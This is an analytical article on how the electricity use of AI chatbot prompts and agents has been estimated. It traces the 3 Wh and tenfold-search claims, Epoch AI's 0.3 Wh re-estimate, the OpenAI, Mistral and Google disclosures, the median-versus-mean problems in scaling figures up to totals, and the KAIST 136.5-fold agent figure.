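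Patel and Ahmad calculated that Google would need 512,821 servers to put ChatGPT into every search. At 6.5 kilowatts each, those servers would use 80 gigawatt-hours a day, which is EPRI's figure. Dividing that by 9 billion searches a day gives 8.9 Wh per search. But Patel and Ahmad had sized the fleet for 320,000 searches a second, or 27.6 billion a day, and dividing the same energy by that number gives 2.9 Wh. They had also called the scenario a "fun thought experiment" that was never going to happen.

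The 6.9 Wh figure, from the analysts New Street Research, used the same assumption of 6.5 kilowatts per server. At that power, 400,000 servers use 62.4 gigawatt-hours a day, which is 6.9 Wh for each of 9 billion daily searches. Of the four AI figures in the chart, only BLOOM's came from a measurement.

Goldman Sachs published its version the same month without the earlier hedges, writing that answering an average ChatGPT query takes "nearly 10 times as much electricity" as answering a Google search. According to the OECD article, The Washington Post repeated the tenfold ratio in June 2024. The article calls the ratio "the 10x Myth" and objects that nobody who used it had defined the cost or the power they meant.

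By early 2025 some journalists were crediting the number to the institutions that had repeated it. The Star's *Generative AI's environmental impact in figures* (2025) attributed it to the IEA, and Trindade Pereira (2025), writing for Euronews, attributed it to EPRI.

### Epoch AI's re-estimate

Epoch AI published its recalculation on 7 February 2025. It still estimated electricity use from computing, but it used GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main general-purpose model, and started from a single answer instead of a fleet of servers.

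1. GPT-4o has up to 400 billion parameters and uses about a quarter of them, 100 billion, for any one token. Each of those takes two calculations, so a token needs 200 billion.
2. A typical answer is 500 tokens, or about 400 words, and needs 100 trillion calculations.
3. An Nvidia H100 chip can do 989 trillion calculations a second. At 10% utilisation the answer takes about one second of one chip's time.
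4. The chip, its share of the server and its share of the building draw at most 1,500 watts, and on average 70% of that, or 1,050 watts.
5. One second at 1,050 watts is 0.29 Wh, which Epoch AI rounds to 0.3.

OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size. Epoch AI had earlier estimated 200 billion parameters, with a plausible range of 100 to 400 billion, and used 400 billion in its energy calculation. It also assumed that GPT-4o is a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters for each token. Developers of comparable models had published ratios of total to active parameters from about 4 to 1 to almost 20 to 1. Epoch AI used 4 to 1, which gives the highest energy estimate.

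The assumed answer length is also on the high side, since responses in a large set of recorded chatbot conversations averaged under 270 tokens. Changing only these two cautious assumptions, to 200 billion parameters and the recorded average length, would lower the estimate to about 0.08 Wh.

The 70% figure comes from tests by researchers at Microsoft's cloud business, who fed chips a steady stream of requests and found that the chips usually drew 60% to 80% of their rated power. Epoch AI also applied the 70% to the server and the building, which the tests did not cover.

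Utilisation is the weakest input. Epoch AI inferred its 10% figure from what hosting companies charged for Llama 3.1 405B, but the two prices it compared, $3.50 and 22 cents, imply about 6%. The lower price also assumes that the chip uses less precise numbers, which let it work twice as fast, whereas the GPT-4o calculation uses the slower speed. The two discrepancies nearly cancel. If the hosting companies made no profit, their prices imply that a chip performs nearly 130 trillion calculations a second, against 99 trillion in the GPT-4o calculation. At the higher speed, the answer would use about 0.23 Wh instead of 0.29. If the prices include any profit, the energy use would be lower still.

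### Where the factor of ten comes from

Epoch AI names answer length as the most important reason for the gap, followed by newer chips and a model with fewer active parameters. It does not put a size on each. Dividing one set of assumptions by the other gives rough sizes:

| | De Vries's server calculation | Epoch AI's estimate | Reduction in energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 2,000 tokens | 500 tokens | 4 times |
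| Active parameters | 175 billion | 100 billion | 1.75 times |
| Calculations per second that a chip achieves | 55 trillion | 99 trillion | 1.8 times |
| Power per chip | 810 W | 1,050 W | 0.77 times (an increase) |
| Energy per answer | 2.9 Wh | 0.29 Wh | about 10 times |

The figure of 55 trillion calculations per second per chip is a result of the older calculation, not an input to it. With 28,936 chips and 195 million requests a day, each request gets 12.8 seconds of chip time. Writing 2,000 tokens with a 175-billion-parameter model takes 700 trillion calculations, which works out to about 55 trillion per second.

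This row is also the least reliable, because it includes everything the other rows leave out. The older server count included idle hours. It may also have included a lot of time spent processing input. Patel and Ahmad listed a "sequence length of 4k", which Epoch AI interprets as 4,000 tokens of input per request, although the phrase could mean input and output together. If processing input took up much of the chips' time, shorter questions explain some of the 1.8 and faster chips explain less.

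Epoch AI rightly criticises de Vries for using the servers' maximum power, but its own newer estimate of power per chip is higher. Assuming that servers draw 70% of their maximum lowers the result, but this reduction is outweighed by the much higher power draw of an H100 server compared with an A100 server and the addition of the building's overhead.

Technical progress accounts for a factor of about 2.5 in the gap, because GPT-4o and the H100 were more efficient than what OpenAI was running in early 2023. The remaining factor of four comes from assuming 2,000-token answers, which were never typical. With 500-token answers, the servers of early 2023 would have used about 0.7 Wh per request. On these assumptions, the figure was about four times too high when de Vries published it and about ten times too high by February 2025.

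### What Epoch AI still had to guess

OpenAI had disclosed none of the inputs. It was unclear whether GPT-4o was the right model, since the smaller GPT-4o mini cost developers less than a tenth as much and may have answered more of the public's questions. Some requests may also have still run on older A100s. Epoch AI calculated that other reasonable assumptions could put a query as low as about 0.1 Wh or as high as 1 to 4 Wh. The old 3 Wh estimate falls within that upper range, so the re-estimate made it unlikely for a typical query but did not rule it out. The case for 0.3 Wh became stronger only when companies published figures of 0.34 and 0.24 Wh later that year. On that basis, Ritchie described the numbers as converging in *How much electricity does AI consume?*

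The re-estimate covered ChatGPT alone and also did not provide a reliable ratio to search. The new ChatGPT figure happens to equal Google's 2009 figure for a search, but that doesn't show that the two now use the same energy. The ChatGPT figure is a 2025 estimate that includes server and building overhead, while Google's is a company statement that leaves out idle machines.

The 0.3 Wh estimate also applies only to short typed questions answered by an ordinary model. Epoch AI put five questions to two of OpenAI's reasoning models and found that they wrote about 2.5 times as many tokens as GPT-4o, but five questions are too few to give more than a rough indication. Long inputs make a bigger difference. A model has to relate each token it reads to the others, so the work grows faster than the length of the text. Epoch AI estimates 2.5 Wh for 10,000 tokens of input, about the length of a long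 magazine article, which is close to the figure it had set out to correct. For 100,000 tokens, or some 200 pages, it estimates 40 Wh, which is 16 times as much energy for ten times the text.

Those two figures assume that OpenAI used the standard method of processing long texts. Google was already offering inputs of a million tokens or more, which would require an extreme amount of computation by that method. More efficient methods therefore almost certainly existed, but Epoch AI did not know whether OpenAI had adopted any. The system also processes each document only once, then stores the results and reuses them, so ten questions about the same 200-page document would use roughly 43 Wh in total, not 400.

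## What did the companies' own figures settle?

In the summer of 2025, three AI companies gave figures for a single request to their chatbots. In June OpenAI's Sam Altman put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 Wh. In July the French developer Mistral published the emissions and water use of one answer from its assistant, Le Chat. In August Google reported 0.24 Wh for the median Gemini prompt and described its measurement method in detail.

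Altman's and Google's figures made 3 Wh look far too high for a short typed question in 2025. The figures can't be used to rank the chatbots by energy use, because the companies counted different things for different requests. Only Mistral had outside reviewers check its work, but it did not publish an electricity figure.

| | OpenAI | Mistral | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | "Average" ChatGPT query | 400-token answer from Le Chat | Median text prompt in the Gemini app |
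| Electricity | 0.34 Wh | Not published | 0.24 Wh |
| Emissions (CO2-equivalent) | Not published | 1.14 g | 0.03 g |
| Water | 0.32 ml | 45 ml | 0.26 ml |
| What the figure counts | Not stated | Computing, cooling and hardware manufacture | Computing, idle machines and building overhead, plus hardware manufacture for emissions |
| Carbon accounting | None | Location-based | Market-based |
| Outside check | None published | Two consultancies | None |

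### Altman's average query

In an essay quoted by Willison (2025), Altman wrote in parentheses that an average query uses about as much energy as an oven does in a little over one second, and about a fifteenth of a teaspoon of water.

In *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, David Mytton, who writes about sustainable computing, noted that Altman did not say whether a query is one exchange or a whole conversation, which model answered it, whether images and documents count, or whether the figure includes cooling and networking. Mytton still welcomed the number and described it as several orders of magnitude below most published estimates. That overstates the gap, since the best-known estimate, 3 Wh, was about nine times higher.

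The significance of Altman's figure depends on what he meant by "average". If he meant the mean of all queries, the figure includes reasoning models and long documents, and is a strong claim about ChatGPT as a whole. If he meant a typical short question, it adds little to Epoch AI's estimate of 0.3 Wh from four months earlier. Altman had access to OpenAI's records, so his number deserves more weight than an outsider's guess, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it was measured or calculated as Epoch AI's was.

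Altman's water figure works out at 0.95 litres per kilowatt-hour, close to the 1.15 litres that Google reports for its own data centres, so he probably left out the water that power stations use.

A year later OpenAI was still relying on other people's work. Its *Environmental Impact of AI* (2025), a page for educators updated in June 2026, calls claims of up to 3 Wh speculative and outdated, and contrasts them with "independent analysis".

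### Mistral's life-cycle assessment

A life-cycle assessment adds up a product's environmental impacts, from making the equipment to using it. Mistral carried one out for its model Mistral Large 2 with the consultancy Carbone 4 and ADEME, the French agency for ecological transition. Two consultancies, Resilio and Hubblo, reviewed the assessment. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) reports 1.14 grams of emissions and 45 millilitres of water for a 400-token answer, excluding the user's device.

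Mistral's emissions figure is 38 times Google's, but part of the gap comes from different accounting methods. With location-based accounting, Google's figure rises from 0.03 grams to about 0.09, which cuts the gap to a factor of 12. The rest could come from longer answers, a less efficient model, dirtier electricity or a fuller count of manufacturing emissions. Neither company published enough data to separate these effects.

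Mistral's result is hard to compare with anything else because it lacks an electricity figure. If electricity caused all 1.14 grams, the answer would have used 2.9 Wh on a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, but 23 Wh on a grid that emits 50. On either grid, the actual use must be lower, because making the hardware caused some of the emissions.

Mistral's larger total is also unclear. Mistral gives 20,400 tonnes as the footprint of training Mistral Large 2, nearly twice the emissions from training Meta's Llama 3 family. But it describes this as the footprint "after 18 months of usage", which suggests the total includes some inference. Willison criticised Mistral for reporting training and inference as a single share, 85.5% of emissions, so readers cannot tell how much each contributed.

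Mistral called the study a first approximation. The company had to approximate the emissions from manufacturing AI chips, a significant part of the total, because nobody had published a reliable inventory of what goes into making one. Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* (2025) calls on chip companies such as Nvidia to release better data.

### How Google measured a prompt

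Google could meter its own machines, so it did not have to guess how busy its chips were or how much power they drew. Elsworth and colleagues worked in four steps:

1. They listed every model that helps to answer a prompt in the Gemini app, including the ones that classify prompts or route them to other models.
2. They identified the machines running those models, recorded the power at each machine's power supply, and tracked how long each machine stood idle.
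3. They multiplied power by time and by PUE to get the total energy for each model.
4. They divided that total by the number of prompts over the same period, which was at least a day.

The table below widens the boundary one step at a time. The last column covers only the tenth of data centres that used the least energy per prompt.

| What the figure counts | All data centres | Most efficient tenth |
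|---|---|---|
| AI chips only | 0.14 Wh | 0.10 Wh |
| Plus the processors and memory beside them | 0.20 Wh | 0.14 Wh |
| Plus idle standby machines | 0.22 Wh | 0.16 Wh |
| Plus cooling and other building overhead | 0.24 Wh | 0.17 Wh |

Counting only the chips therefore lowers Google's result by a factor of 1.7, and choosing the best sites lowers it by another 1.4, to 0.10 Wh. In *How much energy does Google's AI use?*, Vahdat and Dean (2025) say that a less complete method would give this lower figure and that it underestimates the real footprint. But Google's own review of earlier work shows that most outside estimates were above 0.24 Wh. One calculator, EcoLogits, gave between 1.83 and 6.95 Wh for an answer of only 50 tokens. Vahdat and Dean are right that leaving out equipment makes estimates too low, but other assumptions raised most outside estimates by more.

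The factor of 1.7 is useful to researchers who can meter only the chips. It falls between two rules of thumb. The AI Energy Score benchmark's organisers suggest adding 30% for the rest of the server and then 20% for the building, which multiplies chip energy by 1.56. MIT Technology Review doubled chip energy. The right factor depends on the building, and Google's data centres are unusually efficient, with an average PUE of 1.09. At the industry average of 1.52, the same computing would use about 0.33 Wh instead of 0.24 Wh.

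### What "median" means in Google's paper

Google's published figure is the average energy per prompt for one model, not the energy of the median prompt. Elsworth and colleagues calculated this average for each model, ranked the models from lowest to highest, and counted up through their prompts to the halfway point. They reported the average for the model that served the prompt at that point.

Suppose a small model answers 60% of prompts at 0.2 Wh each, a larger one answers 30% at 1 Wh, and a reasoning model answers 10% at 5 Wh. Google's method gives 0.2 Wh, while the mean over all prompts is 0.92 Wh. If the reasoning model's energy use doubled, the mean would rise to 1.42 Wh but Google's figure would stay at 0.2 Wh. If the small model's share of prompts fell from 60% to 45%, Google's figure would rise to 1 Wh, even though no model had become less efficient.

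Google chose the median because a few prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy, either because they are very long or because they go to models running on underused machines. These outliers raise the mean and vary a lot over time. That is a good reason to describe a typical user's prompt by the median. But the median doesn't reflect how much energy the outliers use, so it is a poor basis for estimating a total.

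### The 33-fold fall

Google also reported that the energy used by the median prompt had fallen by a factor of 33 between May 2024 and May 2025. It attributed a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to busier machines. Emissions fell further, by a factor of 44, because Google was also buying more clean power.

Multiplying 0.24 Wh by 33 gives about 8 Wh for the median prompt in May 2024. Google's emissions figures imply the same amount. Emissions from 8 Wh at the 2023 market-based intensity of 135 grams per kilowatt-hour, plus the share for hardware, come to about 1.4 grams, or 44 times the 2025 figure. By Google's figures, a typical Gemini prompt in the spring of 2024 used more than twice the 2.9 Wh that de Vries had estimated for ChatGPT a year earlier.

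That suggests the 33-fold fall came partly from changing which model answered most prompts, though it does not support de Vries's estimate, which was for another company's product. Google's list of improvements includes small models, such as Gemini Flash, that it trains with the help of its larger ones. Because the median depends on a single model, moving most users to a smaller one could lower the figure sharply in one step. Google does not name the models it used in either year, so outsiders cannot separate the effect of switching models from improvements in the technology.

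For users the saving is real either way, and Vahdat and Dean say the answers also got better. But a company can move most of its users to a small model only once, so the rate of the fall is not a reliable guide to later years.

### Objections to Google's figures

Within days, two researchers whose work Google had cited criticised the paper. Windows Central's *They're just hiding the critical information* reports that Shaolei Ren, who studies AI's water use at the University of California, and de Vries (now de Vries-Gao) both objected that Google used market-based emissions and left out the water used to generate electricity. Ren also found the explanation of the median too vague.

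Location-based accounting would roughly triple Google's emissions figure but would reduce its fall over the year only from 44-fold to about 35-fold, since the average emissions of Google's local grids hardly changed. Mytton, in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, thinks the market-based method is reasonable for a figure that covers a worldwide fleet, but wanted Google to publish the location-based figure too. Google published both carbon intensities, so a reader can convert one figure to the other with a single calculation.

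The objection about water is harder to answer. Google's emissions figure includes the power stations that supply its electricity, but its water figure leaves them out. Google says it excludes users' devices and the internet connection because it counts only energy sources under its operational control. That rule does not explain the difference, since Google does not control the power stations. A reader comparing the two figures would not guess that they have different boundaries.

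Mytton considers the exclusion of training a major omission for anyone interested in the full life cycle, and believes that training has used most of the energy so far. Patterson puts inference at three-fifths of AI energy use at Google, which suggests the opposite. Development can still affect a per-prompt figure, and Ostrovsky's 0.6 Wh includes a share of the energy it used.

The paper also covers only typed prompts in the Gemini app, leaving out image and video generation, the models Google rents to other companies, and the AI answers in Google Search. In TechRepublic's *Google Claims One Gemini AI Prompt Uses Five Drops of Water*, the Google engineer Partha Ranganathan defends this by saying that people use the app and the search engine very differently, so a combined figure would mix "apples and oranges". That is a good reason not to combine the products, but Google could have published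 a separate figure for each.

Mytton's most useful request was for the energy used by the 90th and 99th percentile prompts and the energy used per token. Readers could use the percentiles to see how heavy the outliers are, and the per-token figures to compare Gemini with other models on answers of the same length. Google published neither, and did not define a "prompt" precisely.

### What companies have disclosed since

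Google has not updated the per-prompt figure in its main public material. The highlights of its *2026 Environmental Report* do not include a per-prompt figure, and Google still cites the figure's fall between May 2024 and May 2025 on its sustainability site. In the summer of 2026, Fast Company Middle East reported that technology companies had shared little data and described Google's figure as one of the few public estimates.

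Outsiders, meanwhile, went back to making their own estimates. A laboratory at the University of Rhode Island put the average query to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at about 18 Wh, according to Windows Central's article on the Google dispute. That is more than 50 times Altman's figure from two months before. The estimate may well be far too high, because it depends on several assumptions about a model whose size and hardware OpenAI keeps private, but Altman's sentence doesn't contain enough information for anyone to correct it.

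The largest gap is for coding agents, AI systems that carry out long programming tasks by reading files, writing code and running it. Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* reports that the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather logged 1,138 prompts to one of them, Claude Code, over eight weeks in 2026. The agent read and wrote 3.2 billion tokens in response, and three estimation methods put the electricity used at roughly 70 to 330 kWh. At the published rates for chatbot prompts, the same number of prompts would have used about 0.3 kWh.

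Hausfather's range is 60 to 290 Wh per prompt. It is based on outsiders' estimates of energy per token rather than meter readings, and part of the uncertainty is about how much energy a model uses to reread text it has already processed. He is also an unusually heavy user. But even the bottom of his range is hundreds of times Google's median, so a company's figure for typed chatbot questions is almost no guide to this kind of use.

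### How accurate are the measuring tools?

Researchers who want to check such figures can run open models on their own machines, and many use software to estimate the energy. One popular tool, the ML Emissions Calculator, multiplies a processor's rated power by the running time. Another, CodeCarbon, reads the power sensors built into the processors while the model runs.

In *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, Fischer (2025) tested both against a plug-in electricity meter that cost less than 10 euros. He placed the meter between the wall socket and a workstation with one graphics card, pointed a camera at the meter's display, and ran 30 image-recognition models and 20 language models.

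The calculator's estimates ranged from 40% too low to 40% too high. It assumed a constant 300 watts, which was too much for small models and too little for large ones. The most demanding language model drew 534 watts. CodeCarbon's estimates followed the real pattern more closely but were consistently 20% to 30% too low, because its sensors don't measure the power supply, the fans and other parts of the computer. Both tools were much less accurate when a model ran without the graphics card.

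Fischer tested a single workstation, and data-centre machines may behave differently. On a machine like his, CodeCarbon's error is consistent and therefore easy to correct for. An error of 20% to 40% is also small compared with the effect of batching, which can change energy use per request by a factor of three to five, or of answer length, since short and long answers differ by a factor of ten. The estimate of 4 Wh per request for BLOOM came from CodeCarbon and may be somewhat low, but the lack of batching affected it far more.

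### What would make the figures comparable?

AI Energy Score solves part of the problem by running open models on the same tasks and the same type of chip, so differences between its star ratings come from the models. It does not batch requests, which makes the test less realistic and its absolute figures high. ML.ENERGY, the benchmark from Chung's team, does batch requests.

Neither benchmark can test a model that its developer keeps private. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* estimates the energy use of these models. The group measured open models in more than 2,400 test runs, matched each private model to the open models that perform most like it, and estimated its energy use from theirs. The dashboard compares all models at the same number of tokens, so a tendency to write long answers does not raise a model's energy figure.

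Even a careful estimate depends heavily on its default settings. The dashboard assumes gas-fired electricity at 640 grams per kilowatt-hour and a PUE of 1.45, while Google's figures use 94 grams and a PUE of 1.09. The same computing would therefore produce about nine times as much carbon from electricity under the dashboard's defaults as under Google's figures. The group discloses both settings and users can change them, but a journalist who copied the default result would be reporting an estimate for one set of assumptions.

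Estimates from simpler calculators vary even more. *Why Responsible AI Growth Depends on Industry Transparency*, in The Regulatory Review, describes a test in which Vandenbergh, Thorpe and Gilligan of Vanderbilt University put the same inputs into four AI footprint calculators. For one model, the highest estimate was 58 times the lowest. They concluded that such tools cannot replace disclosure by the companies, because nobody can check the results.

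Following an established framework would also change many published results. Cook, Jacob and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Counting Carbon*, reviewed existing methods for assessing the carbon impact of AI and found that most share a set of common principles. Recalculating a published case study using those principles changed its result greatly. They also found that the frameworks do not handle AI's particular features well, including its indirect effects, so figures produced with one would be more consistent but still incomplete.

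No company has disclosed enough for outsiders to compare its product with a competitor's. Mistral stated the length of the answer and had its work reviewed. Google gave the electricity used, broke it down by component and explained its method. A comparable disclosure would combine all of this with percentiles and both kinds of carbon accounting.

### Standards and law

Each company offered its approach as a model for the industry, but the two approaches conflict. Mistral AI recommends using location-based emissions and including all significant manufacturing. It also wants developers to report the total impact of training a model and the additional impact of each use, possibly as a legal requirement. Elsworth and colleagues propose market-based emissions and a boundary that stops at the data centre and excludes training.

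Mistral followed a method for "frugal AI" from AFNOR, the French standards body, along with general international standards for life-cycle assessment and the GHG Protocol's rules for products. It noted that there was no standard specifically for the environmental accounting of language models. The general rules leave many choices open, such as how to divide a chip's manufacturing emissions among all the requests it serves in its lifetime.

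The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to publish energy figures. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, it requires developers of general-purpose models to document their energy consumption, and regulators can consider energy use when deciding whether a model poses a "systemic risk". But developers only have to give this documentation to regulators, on request, so the rule gives users and researchers no figures to compare.

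Elsewhere disclosure is mostly voluntary. Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test*, from July 2026, reports that no law requires companies to publish many of the environmental figures related to AI, and that no common standard covers the ones they do publish. The article compares the environmental reports of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which together have about two thirds of the data-centre capacity in a ranking of 15 companies. De Vries-Gao ranked the four by transparency alone:

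| Company | Rank | What its reports disclose or leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1 | The only one to disclose the water used to generate its electricity |
| Google | 2 or 3 | Strong data on energy efficiency, but no company-wide figure for water efficiency |
| Microsoft | 2 or 3 | New water and power figures for individual data centres |
| Amazon | 4 | The best water-efficiency figure, but the fewest figures overall, and no total for electricity |

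The ranking measures openness, not performance, and it used Meta's 2025 report because the 2026 one had not come out. Amazon ranked last despite reporting the best water efficiency. De Vries-Gao estimated from Google's data that Google would report the worst water efficiency of the four if it published a company-wide figure. Google says it does not publish one because a global average hides local differences in water risk.

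De Vries-Gao used Meta's extra disclosure to calculate that generating the company's electricity used about 24 times as much water as its data centres did, so a figure covering only the data centres would omit most of the water. He cautioned that nobody knows whether this ratio holds for other companies, because they do not publish the equivalent figure. Peter Gleick, a water researcher, told Axios that holding companies responsible for the water used to generate their electricity is "probably not totally fair", though he thought the question legitimate. A company could settle the argument by publishing the two amounts separately.

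Vandenbergh and his colleagues argue that disclosure would also help the industry, because customers could choose efficient models, giving the developers of those models an advantage. They doubt the current American government will require it. Boris Gamazaychikov, a co-founder of Sustainable AI Group, told Axios that he did not expect regulation soon, so pressure would have to come from the technology companies' business customers.

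Four months later, on 27 November 2026, the Energy Information Administration, the US agency for energy statistics, proposed an annual survey of data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the survey would have about 1,400 respondents and that the agency wants to replace estimates with data from individual sites. The public can comment until 26 January 2027. The survey would improve national totals, but it would not show how much electricity a prompt uses, because one data centre can run chatbots, train models and host ordinary websites at the same time.

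## Can a typical figure per prompt be multiplied up to a total?

A survey of whole data centres cannot isolate one product, so people who want a total for a chatbot or a university often multiply a published figure per prompt, such as Google's 0.24 Wh, by the number of prompts. The total is right only if the figure is a mean and the count includes every request the computers handled. Google published a kind of median, and OpenAI never explained what its "average" means. The usual count covers only the prompts that people type, although software now sends many requests on their behalf.

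Suppose ten requests use 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 7.0 Wh, for a total of 10 Wh. The median is 0.3 Wh, so multiplying it by ten gives 3 Wh and misses 70% of the electricity. The mean is 1 Wh, and multiplying that by ten gives the right total, even though nine of the ten requests used less than 1 Wh.

Now suppose that a person typed only five prompts. One of them started an agent, a program in which a model carries out a task in several steps, and the agent sent the other five requests. Multiplying the median by the five typed prompts gives 1.5 Wh, or 15% of the total. The mean no longer gives the right total either, because five times 1 Wh is 5 Wh, half of the energy used.

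### A simulated university

Garland and Heneghan, two researchers at Griffith University in Australia, estimated how large these two errors could be for a real institution. Universities rarely get data on the electricity behind the AI services they buy, so the pair built a simulation:

1. They defined six kinds of request and gave each a spread of question and answer lengths, with many short ones and a few very long ones.
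2. They calculated the energy of each request on Nvidia H200 chips under four model designs. They based these on Mistral Large 3, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, whose developers have published the models' structure.
3. They simulated a university with 20,000 students, drawing at random how many people use AI each week, how many messages they send, what they ask for and how many extra requests their software makes.
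4. They repeated the draw many times and reported the average annual electricity use and its range.

| Kind of request | Median (Wh) | Mean (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Question about a long document | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Code completion | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Answer based on retrieved documents | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Reasoning | 0.85 | 1.60 |
| Deep problem solving | 2.42 | 5.46 |
| All requests | 0.30 | 0.80 |

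Mean electricity use per request is about twice the median for each of the six kinds of request, and 2.7 times the median when all six are combined. The most demanding 10% of requests use 58% of the electricity (rounded to 60% in the paper's highlights), and the top 1% use 23%.

Garland and Heneghan ran three scenarios for the university: AI use as it is in 2026, heavier use in 2026 with the university's support, and a 2030 scenario in which agents do much of the work. Multiplying the median by the prompts that people typed misses about 70% of the electricity in the first scenario and 93% in the last. Their figures allow the shortfall to be split into three factors:

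| | 2026, observed use | 2026, university-supported use | 2030, heavy use of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts typed (millions a year) | 17.2 | 32.1 | 64.6 |
| Requests handled (millions a year) | 19.4 | 44.2 | 140.2 |
| Electricity (MWh a year) | 17.3 | 53.9 | 287.4 |
| Median × prompts typed (MWh a year) | 5.1 | 9.5 | 19.2 |
| Factor from using the median instead of the mean | 2.68 | 2.68 | 2.68 |
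| Factor from uncounted requests | 1.13 | 1.38 | 2.17 |
| Factor from requests heavier than the overall mean | 1.12 | 1.53 | 2.57 |
| Total shortfall | 3.4 times | 5.7 times | 15 times |

Most of the 2026 error comes from the skew, so a company that published its mean would fix most of it. In the 2030 scenario, the other two factors together are twice as large as the skew. Agents cause most of that, because they send more requests and feed the model long documents and the results of earlier steps. Even someone who knew the mean and counted every request would capture only 39% of the 2030 total. The paper's introductory box gives the error as a factor of two to six, but its summary gives 3.4 to 15, so quoting the box understates the result.

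### What the simulation assumes

Some of the inputs come from measurements. Garland and Heneghan took the chips' specifications from Nvidia and used 19 public tests of how fast open models run. They used six of the tests to set one efficiency parameter and the other 13 to check the simulation, which came within a factor of two of the measured speed in 12 of them. Their message counts draw on records of about 26 messages a week per ChatGPT user, 34 at Virginia Tech and 49 at Cedarville University.

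The simulation assumes that ordinary chat makes up 20% to 40% of a university's requests and deep problem solving 2% to 10%, but nobody has measured these shares across a university. It also assumes how many requests an agent sends and how much extra text the agent reads, between 3,000 and 50,000 tokens. Part of the spread comes from pooling four model designs, though a university would probably buy from one supplier. The claim that 10% of requests use 60% of the electricity therefore depends on plausible guesses about how people use AI. The skew itself is more certain because it appears within every kind of request, but its size still depends on the assumed text lengths.

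Rare, very large requests dominate total energy use, and a median gives little information about them. So although Garland and Heneghan find it reassuring that their median of 0.30 Wh is close to the figures from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft's researchers, the match is little evidence about the total.

They call the 2030 scenario a stress test, and its figure of 287 MWh assumes that AI systems become no more efficient. Efficiency would have to improve 5.3-fold to keep the university's electricity use at the level of the supported 2026 scenario, and nearly 17-fold to keep it at today's level. Oviedo and colleagues think that better models, software and chips could together cut energy use by a factor of 8 to 20, so both improvements are possible.

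All of these totals are small for a university. An average American household uses about 10.6 MWh of electricity a year, so the simulated university's AI use in 2026 equals that of fewer than two households, and in the 2030 scenario about 27. Even the top of the 2026 range, 47 MWh, is less than five households use. A total calculated from a typical figure can therefore be wrong by a factor of three even when the true total is too small to matter.

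### A hundred questions and a burrito

In a Washington Post opinion piece on 3 November 2026 about students' use of chatbots, Dunn and Zhao compared a median query to running a microwave for one second, and concluded that asking 100 questions is roughly like heating a burrito. Garland and Heneghan object that the total for 100 questions should be calculated from the mean. In their simulation, 100 requests use about 80 Wh, enough to heat nearly three burritos, rather than 30 Wh.

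Whether the objection holds depends on what the students ask. Garland and Heneghan's 80 Wh is for a hundred requests drawn from all six kinds. By their own figures, a hundred ordinary chat requests would use 26 Wh, slightly less than Dunn and Zhao's comparison implies. If five of the hundred were deep problem-solving requests, the total would double to 52 Wh. The burrito is a fair comparison for students who ask short questions, unless they also give the chatbot difficult problems.

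### How much more do reasoning models use?

Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft estimated a median of 0.31 Wh for ordinary requests, with the middle half between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. They estimated that long reasoning answers use about 13 times as much. If one request in ten needs a long reasoning answer, the total rises to 0.9 + 1.3 = 2.2 times what it would be if all requests were ordinary, while the median barely changes. With the 25-fold difference that Chung's team measured on open models, the total would rise to 3.4 times.

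Their own total for a billion ordinary requests a day is 0.7 gigawatt-hours, an average of 0.7 Wh each. Multiplying their median of 0.31 Wh by a billion would have given 0.31 gigawatt-hours, less than half that total. The gap is this large even before reasoning models are included.

*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) compiles 134 published estimates from 13 sources and adjusts them to cover the same equipment. Five estimates for the default model of a large chatbot agree within a factor of 1.8, so the evidence for an ordinary short answer is now fairly good. The central value for such an answer is 0.34 Wh. For a reasoning answer, the central value is 4.7 Wh, but the range is 1.1 to 34 Wh, and nine of the ten underlying estimates come from a single modelling study.

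Bahi's example of a day's AI use contains 20 short answers, three reasoning answers, one question about a long document, two images and one task for a coding agent. Together they use 176 Wh, 85% of it for the coding task. Multiplying the 27 requests by 0.34 Wh would give 9 Wh, about a twentieth of the total.

### What "up to 136.5 times" covers

In July 2026 news outlets reported that AI agents use 136.5 times as much electricity as chatbots. The number comes from *The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning* (2025), a study by the doctoral student Kim Ji-in and others in Minsoo Rhu's group at KAIST, a South Korean university. KAIST's *Professor Minsoo Rhu's Team First Reveal the Hidden Power Cost* describes the study as the first quantitative analysis of agents' computing demands, delays and energy use.

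According to Financial News (2026), an agent running on a model with 70 billion parameters used an average of 348.41 Wh to answer one question, up to 136.5 times as much as a simple exchange. This implies about 2.6 Wh for the simple exchange. The ratio of 136.5 is therefore the highest among the set-ups that the KAIST team compared and does not describe agents in general.

The kind of agent and the kind of question both push the ratio up. A summary by OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI services, lists two agent designs from research: Reflexion, in which the model reviews its failures and tries again, and LATS, in which it explores several possible courses of action before choosing one. They answered questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from different documents. The baseline was single exchanges from ShareGPT, a collection of recorded chatbot conversations. An agent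 that sends three requests to book a meeting room would have a much lower ratio.

The baseline matters too, because 2.6 Wh is about eight times the usual estimate for a commercial chatbot. Someone who multiplied OpenAI's 0.34 Wh by 136.5 would get 46 Wh for an agent's answer, a figure that nobody measured and that is less than a seventh of what KAIST reported.

Some headlines omitted the qualification "up to". The Korea Times (2026) kept it in its article but not in the title. Pal (2026) went further, describing agents as "over hundred times worse" in the headline of *AI's energy tax was already concerning*. The five-car claim had also lost "up to".

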